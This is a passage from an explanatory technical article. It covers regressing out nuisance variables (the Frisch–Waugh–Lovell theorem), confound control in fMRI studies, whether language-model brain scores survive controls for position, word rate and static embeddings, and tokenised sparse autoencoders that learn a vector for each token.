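Let $\mathbf{y}$ hold the outcome at every text position, such as the activation along one direction. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the predictor of interest, such as a topic label, and let the columns of $\mathbf{N}$ be the nuisance variables, such as the token indicators. A joint fit estimates all the coefficients at once:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{N}\boldsymbol{\gamma} + \mathbf{z}\beta + \mathbf{e}$$

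The residual method regresses $\mathbf{z}$ on $\mathbf{N}$ and keeps the residual, $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$. It then regresses $\mathbf{y}$ on $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ alone. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, this gives the same $\beta$ as the joint fit.

The proof is short. Least squares leaves an error $\mathbf{e}$ at right angles to $\mathbf{z}$ and to every column of $\mathbf{N}$, and therefore to $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$, which is a combination of them. The remainder $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ is also at right angles to $\mathbf{N}$. Taking the dot product of the equation with $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ therefore eliminates the nuisance term and the error:

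$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}}\cdot\mathbf{y} = \beta\,\tilde{\mathbf{z}}\cdot\mathbf{z} = \beta\,\tilde{\mathbf{z}}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$$

Dividing by $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ gives the coefficient from regressing $\mathbf{y}$ on $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ alone. In the data used for fitting, $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ also explains exactly the unique variance of $\mathbf{z}$. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the version for several predictors of interest.

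*The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) notes that statisticians have known the result since Yule's work of 1907. Frisch and Waugh published it in 1933 for removing time trends from economic data, and Lovell extended it in 1963. It is pure linear algebra, so it requires no assumptions about where the data came from. The usual standard errors from the second regression need a correction because they don't account for the number of nuisance coefficients in the first. With 100,000 positions and 50,000 token indicators, the uncorrected standard error would be too small by a factor of about 1.4.

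*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) stresses that residualising the predictor is crucial, while residualising the outcome is optional. The earlier example with tokens A and B shows why. Three-quarters of A's occurrences are in the second context and three-quarters of B's are in the first. For either token, the activation is 2 higher in the second context than in the first.

| Procedure | Estimated effect of context | Activation variance explained by the context predictor |
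|---|---|---|
| Ignore the token | 4 | 57% |
| Fit token and context jointly | 2 | 11% (unique) |
| Remove the token part from the context label | 2 | 11% |
| Remove it from the label and the activation | 2 | 11% |
| Remove it from the activation only | 1.5 | 8% |
| Remove half of it from the context label | 3.4 | 33% |

Removing the token part from the activation but not from the predictor gives an estimate that is too small. The token mean for A includes some of the effect of the second context, where A usually occurs, so subtracting the mean removes that part of the effect too. In general, this procedure multiplies the true effect by $1-R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of the predictor's variance that the nuisance predicts. Here that share is 25 per cent. If tokens predicted 90 per cent of the variance of a topic label, only a tenth of the topic's effect would remain.

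As the last row shows, a ridge penalty in the first step shrinks the predicted part, so subtracting that part leaves some of the nuisance behind. A penalty in the joint fit causes a similar problem. If it cuts the token's coefficient from 4 to 2, the coefficient for context rises from 2 to 3 to compensate. Yamada (2017), in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem for the lasso and the ridge regression*, showed that the equivalence holds if the penalty applies only to the predictors of interest. The same is true of the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients.

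Both procedures can mislead when the nuisance and the predictor of interest are related nonlinearly. Suppose a nuisance $n$ is equally often −1, 0 and 1, and the predictor is $n^2$. A straight line fitted to these points is flat, so linear regression removes nothing, even though $n$ completely determines $n^2$. A joint linear fit misses this relation too. The theorem still holds, so the two procedures give the same misleading answer. Their answers can differ if the second step uses a nonlinear model, which may recover nuisance information that linear removal left behind.

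### Semantic features in visual cortex

Schultheiß and colleagues compared variance partitioning with the residual method on simulated brain responses and on fMRI recordings of people reading stories. For the residual method, they used a linear map to predict one feature space from another and kept the part it didn't predict. They fitted this map once by ordinary least squares and once by ridge regression, the usual choice. For variance partitioning, they used ridge regression for each space alone and banded ridge regression for both together. They evaluated both methods on held-out data.

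In the simulations, where the true amounts of unique and shared variance were known, variance partitioning slightly overestimated the unique variance. Both residual methods tended to underestimate it, and the ridge version was further off. The underestimates are a little surprising, because incomplete removal should raise the estimate, as it does in the table above. Something else must have outweighed that effect, perhaps the penalty in the second regression or errors in the map on new data.

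The story experiment had three feature spaces. The semantic space had 985 features, based on how each word relates to a list of basic English words in Wikipedia. The two low-level spaces were counts of the 26 letters and 4,028 measures of motion energy, which describe the movement of the letters on the screen. The semantic features predicted activity in the prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, which earlier studies had linked to meaning. They also predicted activity in visual cortex, but Schultheiß and colleagues consider that result spurious.

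Controlling for letter counts removed most of the spurious prediction with all three methods, but controlling for motion energy did not. Variance partitioning left the least semantic prediction in visual cortex, the least-squares residual method left more, and the ridge version left the most. Anyone using the ridge version would have wrongly concluded that motion energy could not explain the semantic prediction.

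Schultheiß and colleagues conclude that the residual method, unlike variance partitioning, requires a careful check that the feature spaces depend on each other linearly. But by the theorem, a nonlinear dependence would affect both methods equally under ordinary least squares. The difference between the methods more likely comes from the penalties and the number of features, since a map from 4,028 motion measures is much harder to estimate than one from 26 letter counts.

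Schultheiß and colleagues also ranked the methods on the assumption that visual cortex does not represent meaning, so the lowest score was best. That assumption is reasonable, but a method that removed too much would also score low. In the simulations, variance partitioning erred slightly upwards, so it does not seem to win by removing too much. They tested only two feature spaces at a time, and they note that their simulations did not include nonlinear relations.

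### Orthogonalising correlated predictors

In fMRI experiments, researchers often residualise one predictor on another when the two are correlated. *A simple solution for model comparison in bold imaging* recommends this for studies of reward, where the size of a reward and its difference from what the person expected are highly correlated. It argues that the correlation makes estimates unreliable and can lead researchers to assign a function to the wrong brain area. Residualising is also simpler than the Bayesian model comparison that others had proposed.

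Mumford, Poline and Poldrack (2015) argue in *Orthogonalization of Regressors in fMRI Models* that orthogonalising does not solve the problem of correlated predictors, though many researchers believe it does. They simulated 20 people who saw a stimulus and, shortly afterwards, feedback. The true responses were 1 for the stimulus and 2 for the feedback. When they residualised the feedback predictor on the stimulus predictor, the feedback estimates did not change, as the theorem requires, but the stimulus estimate rose to about 3 because the stimulus predictor now accounted for all the variance that the two shared.

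The inflated estimate also varied less between people, so it looked more statistically convincing. The estimates from the ordinary joint fit varied widely but were right on average, and their standard errors reflected the uncertainty. Mumford and colleagues therefore see no need for a correction.

The order of removal matters too. Up to version 8, the fMRI software SPM automatically residualised certain predictors on those entered before them. If a researcher entered reaction time and stimulus intensity this way, whichever came first got the variance they shared. Residualising head motion on the task is particularly risky, because signal caused by movement that coincides with the task is then attributed to the task.

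Mumford and colleagues do accept orthogonalising when it makes a coefficient easier to interpret. For example, subtracting the average age from everyone's age changes the model's constant term from the predicted response at age zero to the average response.

### Confounds in decoding

Decoding predicts a property of the person or stimulus from brain data, the reverse of what an encoding model does. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict gender from brain scans of 217 people without using overall brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6. They regressed every voxel on brain size, subtracted the predicted part, and trained a classifier on the rest.

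Removing the confound from the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test parts often made the gender classifier do significantly worse than guessing. Removing a confound closely related to gender pushes each voxel's correlation with gender towards zero over the whole sample. If a voxel then has a slight positive correlation in the training part, it must have a negative one in the test part, so the classifier learns the wrong rule. In simulations with 1,000 random features and a confound that matched the target perfectly, accuracy fell to 0 per cent.

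Snoek and colleagues still defend removing a nuisance first if this is done within cross-validation. They estimated the effect of brain size on the training data only, then subtracted that estimate from both the training and test data. Accuracy was lower than without any control, as one would expect, but above chance in every analysis.

This bias might explain a disagreement about whether brain activity reveals which rule a person is following. Todd and colleagues removed reaction time from the data before decoding, and could no longer decode the rule in many voxels. Woolgar and colleagues included reaction time as a covariate when they estimated the activity patterns, and found widespread decoding. Snoek and colleagues suggest that Todd's result may be an artefact of removing reaction time from the whole dataset.

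Adding the confound to the classifier's inputs doesn't help, because it can only raise the accuracy, and we can't tell from the accuracy where the information came from. Dropping participants until the confound and the target are unrelated introduces its own bias. Snoek and colleagues had to discard 40 to 46 per cent of the participants, yet the classifier often did better. In a simulation chosen to show the effect clearly, the classifier had been wrong about 75 per cent of the discarded cases and only 20 per cent of the retained ones. Balancing text so that each token is equally common in every topic could therefore inflate results if it mostly discards the difficult passages.

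### The global signal

The longest dispute concerns the global signal, the average fMRI signal over the whole brain. Researchers who study how brain regions fluctuate together often regress this average out of every voxel, because breathing, heart rate and head motion affect the whole brain at once. In 2009, Kevin Murphy and Michael Fox co-wrote separate papers that reached opposite conclusions about this practice, and they later reviewed the evidence together in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* (Murphy and Fox, 2017).

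The bias arises because, after the removal, the regression coefficients that relate any chosen region to all the voxels average exactly zero across the brain. Some must therefore be negative unless all are zero, even if every region originally rose and fell together. This cast doubt on an influential 2005 finding that two large brain networks work in opposition. Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013) found in *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons* that the procedure also changed which pairs of regions were most strongly correlated, and that it reversed the direction of a difference between autistic participants and a comparison group.

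Defenders of global signal removal reply that the arithmetic does not determine which regions become negatively correlated, or whether the pattern is consistent across people. Some studies find negatively correlated networks without it. Removal can also reduce the effects of motion and breathing and bring the estimated connections closer to known anatomy.

Murphy and Fox agree that the global signal contains both neural activity and noise, so whether to remove it depends on the research question. They use the analogy of ripples on a windy pond, where someone should subtract the common motion to find where a pebble fell, but not to find the wind's direction.

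New data have not settled how much neural activity global signal regression removes. Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Global signal regression reduces connectivity patterns related to physiological signals*, recorded fMRI, electrical brain activity, heart rate and breathing together. The global signal correlated at about 0.6 with heart rate and breathing, but only about −0.1 with electrical activity. Removing it did not significantly change the connection patterns related to electrical activity, but with 11 participants the study could easily have missed a change.

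However, Gonzalez-Castillo, Caballero-Gaudes and colleagues (2026) found in 439 scans that removing the global signal made the data look less noisy by a standard measure, but reduced the part of the signal that reflects blood oxygen and made predictions of fluid IQ scores worse (*A new fMRI quality metric using multi-echo information*). They attribute this mainly to the loss of signal from neural activity.

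### Head motion and letters

Head motion changes the recording but is not part of how the brain understands a story, so a perfect correction would remove nothing these researchers want to study. In practice, motion may coincide with the task, and removing it then also removes some of the real response. A better experiment could make motion independent of the task.

Readers recognise words by their letters, and the words carry the meaning, so no experiment can make written meaning independent of the letters on the page. Removing everything that letters predict therefore tests only whether a brain area responds to anything they don't predict.

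This removes more meaning when the low-level description is more detailed. "Listen" and "silent" have the same letter counts, so removing the counts of the 26 letters leaves the difference in meaning between them. Removing a separate indicator for every written word would remove all lexical meaning, as token indicators do for a language model.

The global signal falls in between, because it mixes breathing with neural activity. Snoek and colleagues point out that what counts as a nuisance also depends on the researcher's aim. One study might treat substance abuse as a confound when predicting schizophrenia, and another might do the reverse.

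### What can go wrong with token means

Subtracting token means avoids one of these problems. A linear map from motion energy may miss a nonlinear relation, but no function of the token predicts the activation better than the token means do. An SAE can still detect the token from the remainders, because its encoder is nonlinear. In the earlier variant of the four-value example, the remainders were −1 and +1 for token A and −3 and +3 for token B, so a latent with a threshold of 2 would fire only on B.

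Ridge regression shrinks the means of rare tokens toward the overall mean, so subtracting those means leaves some token information in the activations. With a penalty of 50, a token that occurs 50 times keeps half of its distance from the overall mean. The dictionary could then learn latents for rare tokens, and a researcher who assumes token information has been removed might think those latents represent context.

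Unshrunk token means create the opposite problem if they are estimated from the dictionary's training text. If a token occurs twice, subtracting its mean leaves two remainders that are exact opposites, even if both occurrences are in articles about plant biology. This is the token version of the below-chance bias in decoding, and estimating the means on separate documents avoids it.

More data would not fix the problem with removing the token part from only the activation. In the example where tokens are tied to contexts, the means of A and B differ by 5, but changing the token in a fixed context changes the activation by only 4. As with Mumford's stimulus and feedback, one variable is credited with everything the two share. The token mean for "photosynthesis" would include most of the plant-biology topic, so subtracting it would leave little of that topic in the activation on that word.

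Token means also force some values to be negative, much as global signal regression does. Suppose "bank" has its financial sense in nine out of ten occurrences and means a riverside in the tenth, and that the activation is $\mathbf{v}_{\text{finance}}$ or $\mathbf{v}_{\text{river}}$ accordingly. The remainders are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{finance:}\quad & 0.1\,(\mathbf{v}_{\text{finance}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{river}})\\
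\text{river:}\quad & -0.9\,(\mathbf{v}_{\text{finance}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{river}})
\end{aligned}
$$

The word's common meaning almost disappears, while its rare meaning becomes nine times as large and partly consists of the absence of finance. This could help find unusual uses of a word, but it would be a poor basis for a latent meant to fire whenever a text is about finance.

A joint fit such as the tokenised SAE can avoid this, because the token's vector adjusts to whatever the latents contribute on that token. A finance latent could fire at full strength on every financial "bank" without making the reconstruction worse. But if the sparsity penalty applies only to the latents, it would still favour storing the financial meaning, which is more common, in the vector for "bank" and using a latent only for the riverside meaning.

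## What happened when brain studies of language models controlled for simple features?

Language-model activations predict how the human brain responds to language, and many researchers took this as a sign that models and brains process meaning in similar ways. They usually fit an encoding model to predict people's brain responses to a text from a language model's activations on that text. Its brain score is how well it predicts responses to text it was not fitted on. But activations also carry word identity, position and sentence length, so a high brain score could come from any of these.

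In the most cited of these studies, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study's three main findings. GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, had the best brain scores, and in one dataset it accounted for all the variance that was not noise. Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores. Networks with random weights did surprisingly well too. Schrimpf and colleagues took the first two findings as evidence that the brain also understands language by predicting it, and the third as a sign that the transformer architecture itself makes a network more brain-like.

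Such claims are still common. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues found that as models learned linguistic rules during training, they matched the brain's language areas more closely. But *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* warns that the inference is often made backwards. A model can predict brain activity without working like the brain, even though a model that did work like the brain should predict it.

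### Neighbouring sentences in the training and test data

Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf's group had used. In the first, ten people read short passages one sentence at a time in an fMRI scanner. In the second, five people read 52 sentences word by word while electrodes recorded directly from their brains. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner.

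Schrimpf and colleagues split the data into training and test sets at random, so the regression was often trained on some sentences of a passage and tested on others from the same passage. Brain signals recorded close together in time resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the text. To find out how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues created a set of predictors that contains no language. Its values are similar for neighbouring moments in a passage and unrelated between passages.

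With randomly divided data, these made-up predictors did about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. They accounted for over 80 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passage data, over 50 per cent in the electrode data and nearly all of it in the story data. When the researchers instead held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the predictors' score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

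How the data was divided also changed which layers looked most brain-like. In the passage data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored best with random division, while its middle layers scored best when whole passages were held out. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores was then no longer significant among models whose activations depend on context. Random division causes the same kind of leak that makes it safer to estimate token means on separate documents. Most of the field is unaffected, since only one of the 28 studies that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed on other datasets had divided its data at random.

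### Position, length and single words

Proper test data do not settle what GPT2-XL's remaining score comes from. In an earlier paper from the same group, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, added feature spaces one at a time to a joint model of the passage data, starting with the simplest:

- the position of the sentence in its passage, and the number of words in it;
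- the static embeddings of the content words, added up over the sentence;
- a separate vector for each sense of a word, so that "mouse" the animal differs from "mouse" the device;
- the structure of the sentence, which they represented by averaging GPT2-XL's activations over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words.

At each step, the researchers calculated how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL could also be explained by the simpler features. The passage data come from two experiments.

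| Features in the model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Adding static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Adding word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Adding sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The static embeddings resemble the token means discussed earlier, because Feghhi and colleagues made them by averaging a language model's activations across occurrences of each word. They also replaced each pronoun with the noun it referred to, which adds a little context. But the result hardly changed when they kept the pronouns and used GloVe, a widely used set of static embeddings. Features with no contextual processing then accounted for 85 and 90 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained.

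These are percentages of a small amount, because GPT2-XL on its own explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variance in the responses to held-out sentences. Much of the remaining variance is probably noise. The order of the steps also matters, because earlier features get credit for whatever they share with later ones. In the table, senses and sentence structure add little to the simpler features, but sense vectors alone might have done nearly as well as static vectors.

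Hadidi and colleagues later repeated the analysis on all three datasets. In the passage data, position, word rate (the number of words per brain measurement) and GloVe accounted for over 85 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained. In the electrode data, position alone accounted for over 80 per cent. In the story data, position and word rate accounted for nearly all of it, but this means little because GPT2-XL explained almost nothing there. Adding GPT2-XL to these simple features significantly improved the prediction in about 3.4 per cent of voxels and 4.7 per cent of electrodes. Three other language models gave similar results.

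Position may reflect language processing in these experiments, though. In the electrode data, activity at many sites rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the researchers who collected the data attributed this to the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A counter from one to eight will predict such a rise whatever causes it. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their position feature captures position itself, linguistic content that varies with position, or both.

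The same overlap weakens an influential claim about word meaning. In 2024, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues concluded from the passage data that word meaning, rather than sentence structure, is the main reason language models match the brain's language areas. They too had split the data at random. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for about 55 per cent of what GloVe explained and over 80 per cent of what sentence structure explained. Word meaning still explains more than sentence structure, but it significantly improved on position and word rate in only 7.6 per cent of voxels. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that this dataset is not suitable for separating word meaning from sentence structure.

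Position and word rate also explain why networks with random weights did so well, accounting for over 98 per cent of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained in every dataset. Feghhi and colleagues explained how such a network carries this information in the passage data. The nonlinear step in its first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so the sum of the activations of a sentence's tokens grows with the sentence's length. The network also adds a fixed vector for each position, which identifies the position even if the vector is random. Heap and colleagues' result with SAEs is similar, in that a score meant to reveal what a model has learned was high for an untrained network.

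### Does context help with longer stories?

Hadidi and colleagues found that activations that depend on context had higher brain scores than static embeddings in all three datasets, which suggests that the scores don't come mostly from single words. But the advantage need not come from contextual meaning, because activations also encode position, which static embeddings lack. Predictors that contained only position and word rate rivalled the contextual models on the electrode data and beat them on the story data.

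Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, made the comparison with much more data, using recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* for about an hour and a half. Activations from a multilingual version of BERT did not consistently predict brain responses better than static embeddings, although they explained some unique variance. The scores changed little from layer to layer, even though the activations changed steadily. Yang and colleagues suggest that brain scores mostly reflect word information that every layer keeps.

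Their design limited how much context could help, because the language model received only the current sentence, 15 words on average, and nothing from earlier in the story. The highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, which suggests that the sound or timing of the words contributed to the match.

Other studies do find an advantage for context. Yang and colleagues cite electrode recordings in which GPT-2's activations predicted activity at more sites than GloVe did and explained unique variance at some of them, though GloVe still predicted many. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets they analysed, and note that studies with more data and longer, more natural stories often find higher brain scores for models that are better at predicting the next word. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports a broader negative result, in which controls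 explained all 146 combined comparisons, but only 35 of the 414 underlying model scores were positive to begin with.

### A semantic map computed from words

Feghhi and colleagues treat static word embeddings as part of the simple baseline, but some of the best-known work on meaning in the brain uses the same kind of vectors as semantic features. In 2016, Huth, de Heer and colleagues mapped where the cortex responds to different kinds of meaning while people listen to stories. They described each word by 985 numbers, using the same semantic space that Schultheiß and colleagues used in their reading experiment. Words for concrete objects, for example, predicted activity in one set of areas, and words about emotions or social life predicted it in others.

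A word has the same 985 numbers every time it occurs, so removing word identity would remove the whole map. Let $\mathbf{N}$ have one row for each brain scan and one column for each word in the vocabulary, and let it count how often each word occurred during that scan. Let $\mathbf{E}$ hold the 985 numbers for each word. The semantic features of the story are then

$$\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{N}\mathbf{E}$$

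A regression of $\mathbf{S}$ on $\mathbf{N}$ predicts $\mathbf{S}$ perfectly, and the same holds for delayed copies of the features. Given enough data, a joint fit would also give the semantic features no unique variance, as it would for any measure of lexical meaning. The map is still a map of lexical meaning, and hardly anyone would conclude that it has nothing to do with meaning. "Bank" has the same place on it in a story about money as in one about a river.

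In the speech study by Daube and colleagues, simple measures of the sound removed the need to assume that the responses reflected phonetic categories. But word counts are not a simpler description than the semantic space, because they need a separate weight for every word in the stories, whereas the semantic space needs 985 weights for any number of words. The semantic space can also predict the response to a word that did not occur in the training stories, such as "ocelot", from the responses to other animal words, which word counts cannot do. If these predictions are accurate for new words, the brain must respond similarly to words with similar vectors, and word identity alone cannot explain that. Dividing variance between the two sets of predictors would miss this evidence, because everything the semantic features explain would be attributed to word counts.

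### SAE latents as predictors of brain responses

Two studies from 2026 replace the language model's activations with SAE latents, which lets researchers test which latents the match with brain activity depends on. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* trained SAEs on GPT2-XL and Llama 3.1 8B and used the latents to predict fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. GPT-4 sorted the latents into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related and other categories, and two graduate students checked a sample of the labels.

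At layer 24 of GPT2-XL, where prediction was best, the semantic latents alone reached 94 per cent of the full dictionary's score, measured as the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Measured by variance explained, they reached 88 per cent.

| Predictors | Correlation | Share of the full dictionary's score |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 0.304 | 100% |
| Semantic latents | 0.285 | 94% |
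| Random latents with the same total variance | 0.213 | 70% |
| The same number of random latents | 0.198 | 65% |
| All latents except the semantic ones | 0.189 | 62% |
| Syntactic latents | 0.127 | 42% |
| Lexical latents | 0.019 | 6% |

The dictionary still reached 62 per cent without any semantic latents, so the 94 per cent does not mean that the other latents predict almost nothing. Different groups of latents overlap in much of what they predict. Random groups also did well, presumably in part because 41 per cent of the latents at this layer were labelled semantic. Word rate may have helped as well. The researchers spread each word's latent values over time to imitate the blood-flow response, so the values of neighbouring words add up, and almost any large group of latents will indicate how fast the speaker was talking.

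In this study, "lexical" refers only to the surface form of a token, such as the endings "-tion", "-ment" and "-ness", so the low score for lexical latents does not show that words as such do not matter. A latent that fires on "dog", "house", "car", "table" and "tree" counts as semantic, as does one that fires on "sad", "joy" and "terrified", though a list of tokens might predict both quite well. GPT-4 labelled each latent from the 20 tokens on which it was most active, with five tokens of context around each, and this gave it little evidence of whether the latent depended on anything beyond the token itself. The semantic group therefore mixes lexical with contextual meaning, and the 94 per cent does not show how much comes from either.

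None of the fMRI models included word identity, word frequency or a static embedding as a competing predictor. The closest to a token-level control was a separate model based on ratings of how concrete, pleasant, arousing and social each word is. It reached a correlation of only 0.194, and the researchers attribute the latents' higher score to their sensitivity to context. But about 6,700 semantic latents would describe a word's meaning far more fully than four ratings even if the latents ignored context. A fairer comparison would replace each latent's value with its average for the current token and measure how far the score falls.

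The same study used much stronger controls when it predicted how long people take to read each word. The controls were the word's frequency, length and position, the frequency and length of the previous word, and how predictable the word was from the last few words. The semantic latents still clearly improved the prediction, while random non-semantic latents did not. The semantic latents also added some predictive power to the four word ratings. This rules out several shallow statistics as the full explanation, but not lexical meaning, since words of the same length and frequency can have different meanings.

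In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) always controlled for one simple feature, surprisal, in their main brain models. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a token in its context, here averaged over the sentence. It is high when the words are hard to predict. Eight people listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a high-resolution scanner. For each voxel, a first regression selected an average of 18 latents from a dictionary of about 32,000 for Gemma 2 2B, and a second regression combined these with surprisal.

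The latents added nothing significant beyond surprisal in voxels that earlier work had linked to hard-to-process sentences, but they added a good deal in voxels that distinguish abstract from concrete sentences. Among the language areas, the latents helped clearly in the temporal lobe but made no significant difference in the middle frontal gyrus. In two other datasets, too, the middle frontal gyrus gained least and the front of the temporal lobe gained most. Without surprisal in the model, the frontal responses could easily have been mistaken for responses to whatever the selected latents represent.

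Surprisal depends on context, however, so it does not control for which words are present. None of the comparison models included word identity or a static embedding alongside the latents. Lepori and colleagues tested Huth's 985 word features separately, and their model predicted the language areas better than those features did. But a higher total score does not show how much of their predictions overlap. One of the latents that often helped to predict brain responses fires on possessive pronouns such as "his" and "their", and a list of tokens would almost perfectly predict when it fires.

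The regressions for the language areas often selected latents 44 and 71, which Lepori and colleagues interpret as indirect measures of word frequency, a shallow statistic that surprisal partly covers. Latent 44 was one of the two selected most often. Latents 44 and 71 both fire on the first token of a sentence. If a latent has the value $h$ on that token and zero elsewhere, its average over a sentence of $n$ tokens is $h/n$, so it measures how many tokens the sentence has. All the sentences had the same number of words, and the tokenizer splits rare words into more pieces than common ones, so a higher token count suggests rarer words.

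## Can a dictionary be trained with the token part set aside?

The brain studies used dictionaries trained without any control for tokens, so many of the latents may already have been token detectors. Dooms and Wilhelm build this control into training with a tokenised SAE, which learns a vector for each token in the vocabulary and adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction, so the latents don't have to supply it. Training a dictionary on activations minus their token means would also free the latents from representing the token part, but it changes what a latent can represent.

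### A learned vector for each token

Ordinary SAE training stores activations and discards the tokens they came from. A tokenised SAE needs both, because its decoder adds the current token's vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ to the usual sum. The encoder still reads the full activation, and training updates the encoder, the decoder and $\mathbf{u}_t$ together to reduce the reconstruction error. After training, the encoder can compute the latents' values without the table of token vectors.

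Dooms and Wilhelm initialize $\mathbf{u}_t$ to a fraction $\alpha$ of the activation the token produces alone. They initialize the encoder's weights to the decoder's directions multiplied by $1-\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 worked well throughout, though every value they tried beat the ordinary SAE. They used activations from lone tokens rather than averages over real text because they expected less noise, but did not compare the two rigorously.

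The token vectors also need a higher learning rate, because each one changes only when its token occurs. In a GPT-2 SAE with 12,288 latents, 30 of them active at a time, the average latent is active about 120 times as often as the average token occurs. The best results came from a learning rate up to 100 times that of the rest of the SAE.

The table adds 3 to 5 per cent to training time but takes a lot of memory. For GPT-2 it holds about 39 million numbers, twice as many as the encoder and decoder together. For Gemma 2 2B, which has a larger vocabulary and longer activation vectors, it would hold about 590 million. A table of only the most common tokens would take much less memory.

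### Why the token vectors are not token means

Suppose the latents are fixed. The $\mathbf{u}_t$ that minimises the squared error is then the average of whatever the rest of the decoder leaves over on that token:

$$\mathbf{u}_t = \mathbf{m}_t - \mathbf{b} - \sum_i \bar f_{i,t}\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{m}_t$ is the token mean and $\bar f_{i,t}$ is the average value of latent $i$ on token $t$. Putting this into the decoder gives

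$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{m}_t + \sum_i \big(f_i(\mathbf{x}) - \bar f_{i,t}\big)\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Each latent therefore contributes only the difference between its activation and its average activation across occurrences of the current token. A latent that fires equally strongly on every "the" and nowhere else contributes nothing, so training does not favor keeping it.

The second equation also shows why this is a joint fit. It removes the token part from both the latents and the activation, as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem requires, whereas subtracting token means removes it only from the activation. In practice, training only approximates this solution, and the approximation is probably worst for rare tokens, whose vectors rarely change.

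The trained vectors show that the table and the latents each supply part of the reconstruction. In GPT-2, the vectors kept about 0.6 of the lone-token activation in the middle layers and about 0.5 in later layers. In Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 0.45 and 0.4. The data alone do not determine this split. Dooms and Wilhelm describe one run that settled near 0.3 and another, with a different starting balance, that rose towards 0.5 and had a lower loss.

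Training also made the vectors better at identifying tokens. The closest token vector matched the current token for 88 to 98 per cent of prompts in layers 5 to 10, compared with 35 to 77 per cent for the lone-token activations. This could help people trace how one part of a model affects another. If a later component reads along a token vector's direction, it is probably using the identity of the current token, or of a group of similar tokens such as "The" and "the", which have nearly the same vector.

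### Reconstruction and training speed

On layer 8 of GPT-2, Dooms and Wilhelm compared several types of SAE with and without the table, training each on about 300 million tokens. The tokenised versions reached the same reconstruction with about 25 per cent fewer active latents, for example 30 instead of 40. That count excludes the token vector, but including it would change little. The comparison for the SAE with a sparsity penalty failed because a human error left the tokenised version's token vectors at their starting values throughout training.

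They also trained top-k SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest latent values, on layers 5 to 11. The tokenised SAEs matched the final scores of ordinary SAEs 6 to 10 times sooner. For Pythia-1.4B, they measured how much the model's next-token loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation.

| Increase in loss, Pythia-1.4B | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k SAE | 7.6% | 8.1% | 15.5% |
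| Tokenised top-k SAE | 4.5% | 5.5% | 12.1% |

These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, and stopping early favours whichever method learns faster. The two researchers saw no sign of the ordinary SAEs catching up, but only longer training would show whether they would. The table removed 41 per cent of the added loss at layer 12 and 22 per cent at layer 20, so its benefit may shrink with depth.

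A reader of Dooms and Wilhelm's post objected that the table gives a tokenised SAE 50,257 extra vectors, and that any SAE might improve if it were that much larger. Dooms and Wilhelm replied by comparing two SAEs of similar total size. The tokenised one, with 6,144 latents plus the table, had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary one with 49,152 latents, though the ordinary one was improving slightly faster when training stopped at 130 million tokens. The reader then suggested matching the sizes exactly and training for 300 million tokens, which Dooms and Wilhelm agreed would be fair.

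They also considered the opposite objection, that a very wide dictionary has latents to spare for tokens. They replied that most people use dictionaries of about 25,000 latents. A better answer might be that even in a very wide dictionary, a token latent uses up one of the 30 or so places available at each position.

Good reconstruction is not evidence that a dictionary has moved away from tokens. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, did the reverse of setting tokens aside, by adding a term to the loss that pulls each latent's direction towards the nearest token embedding:

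$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_t\, \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{e}_t)$$

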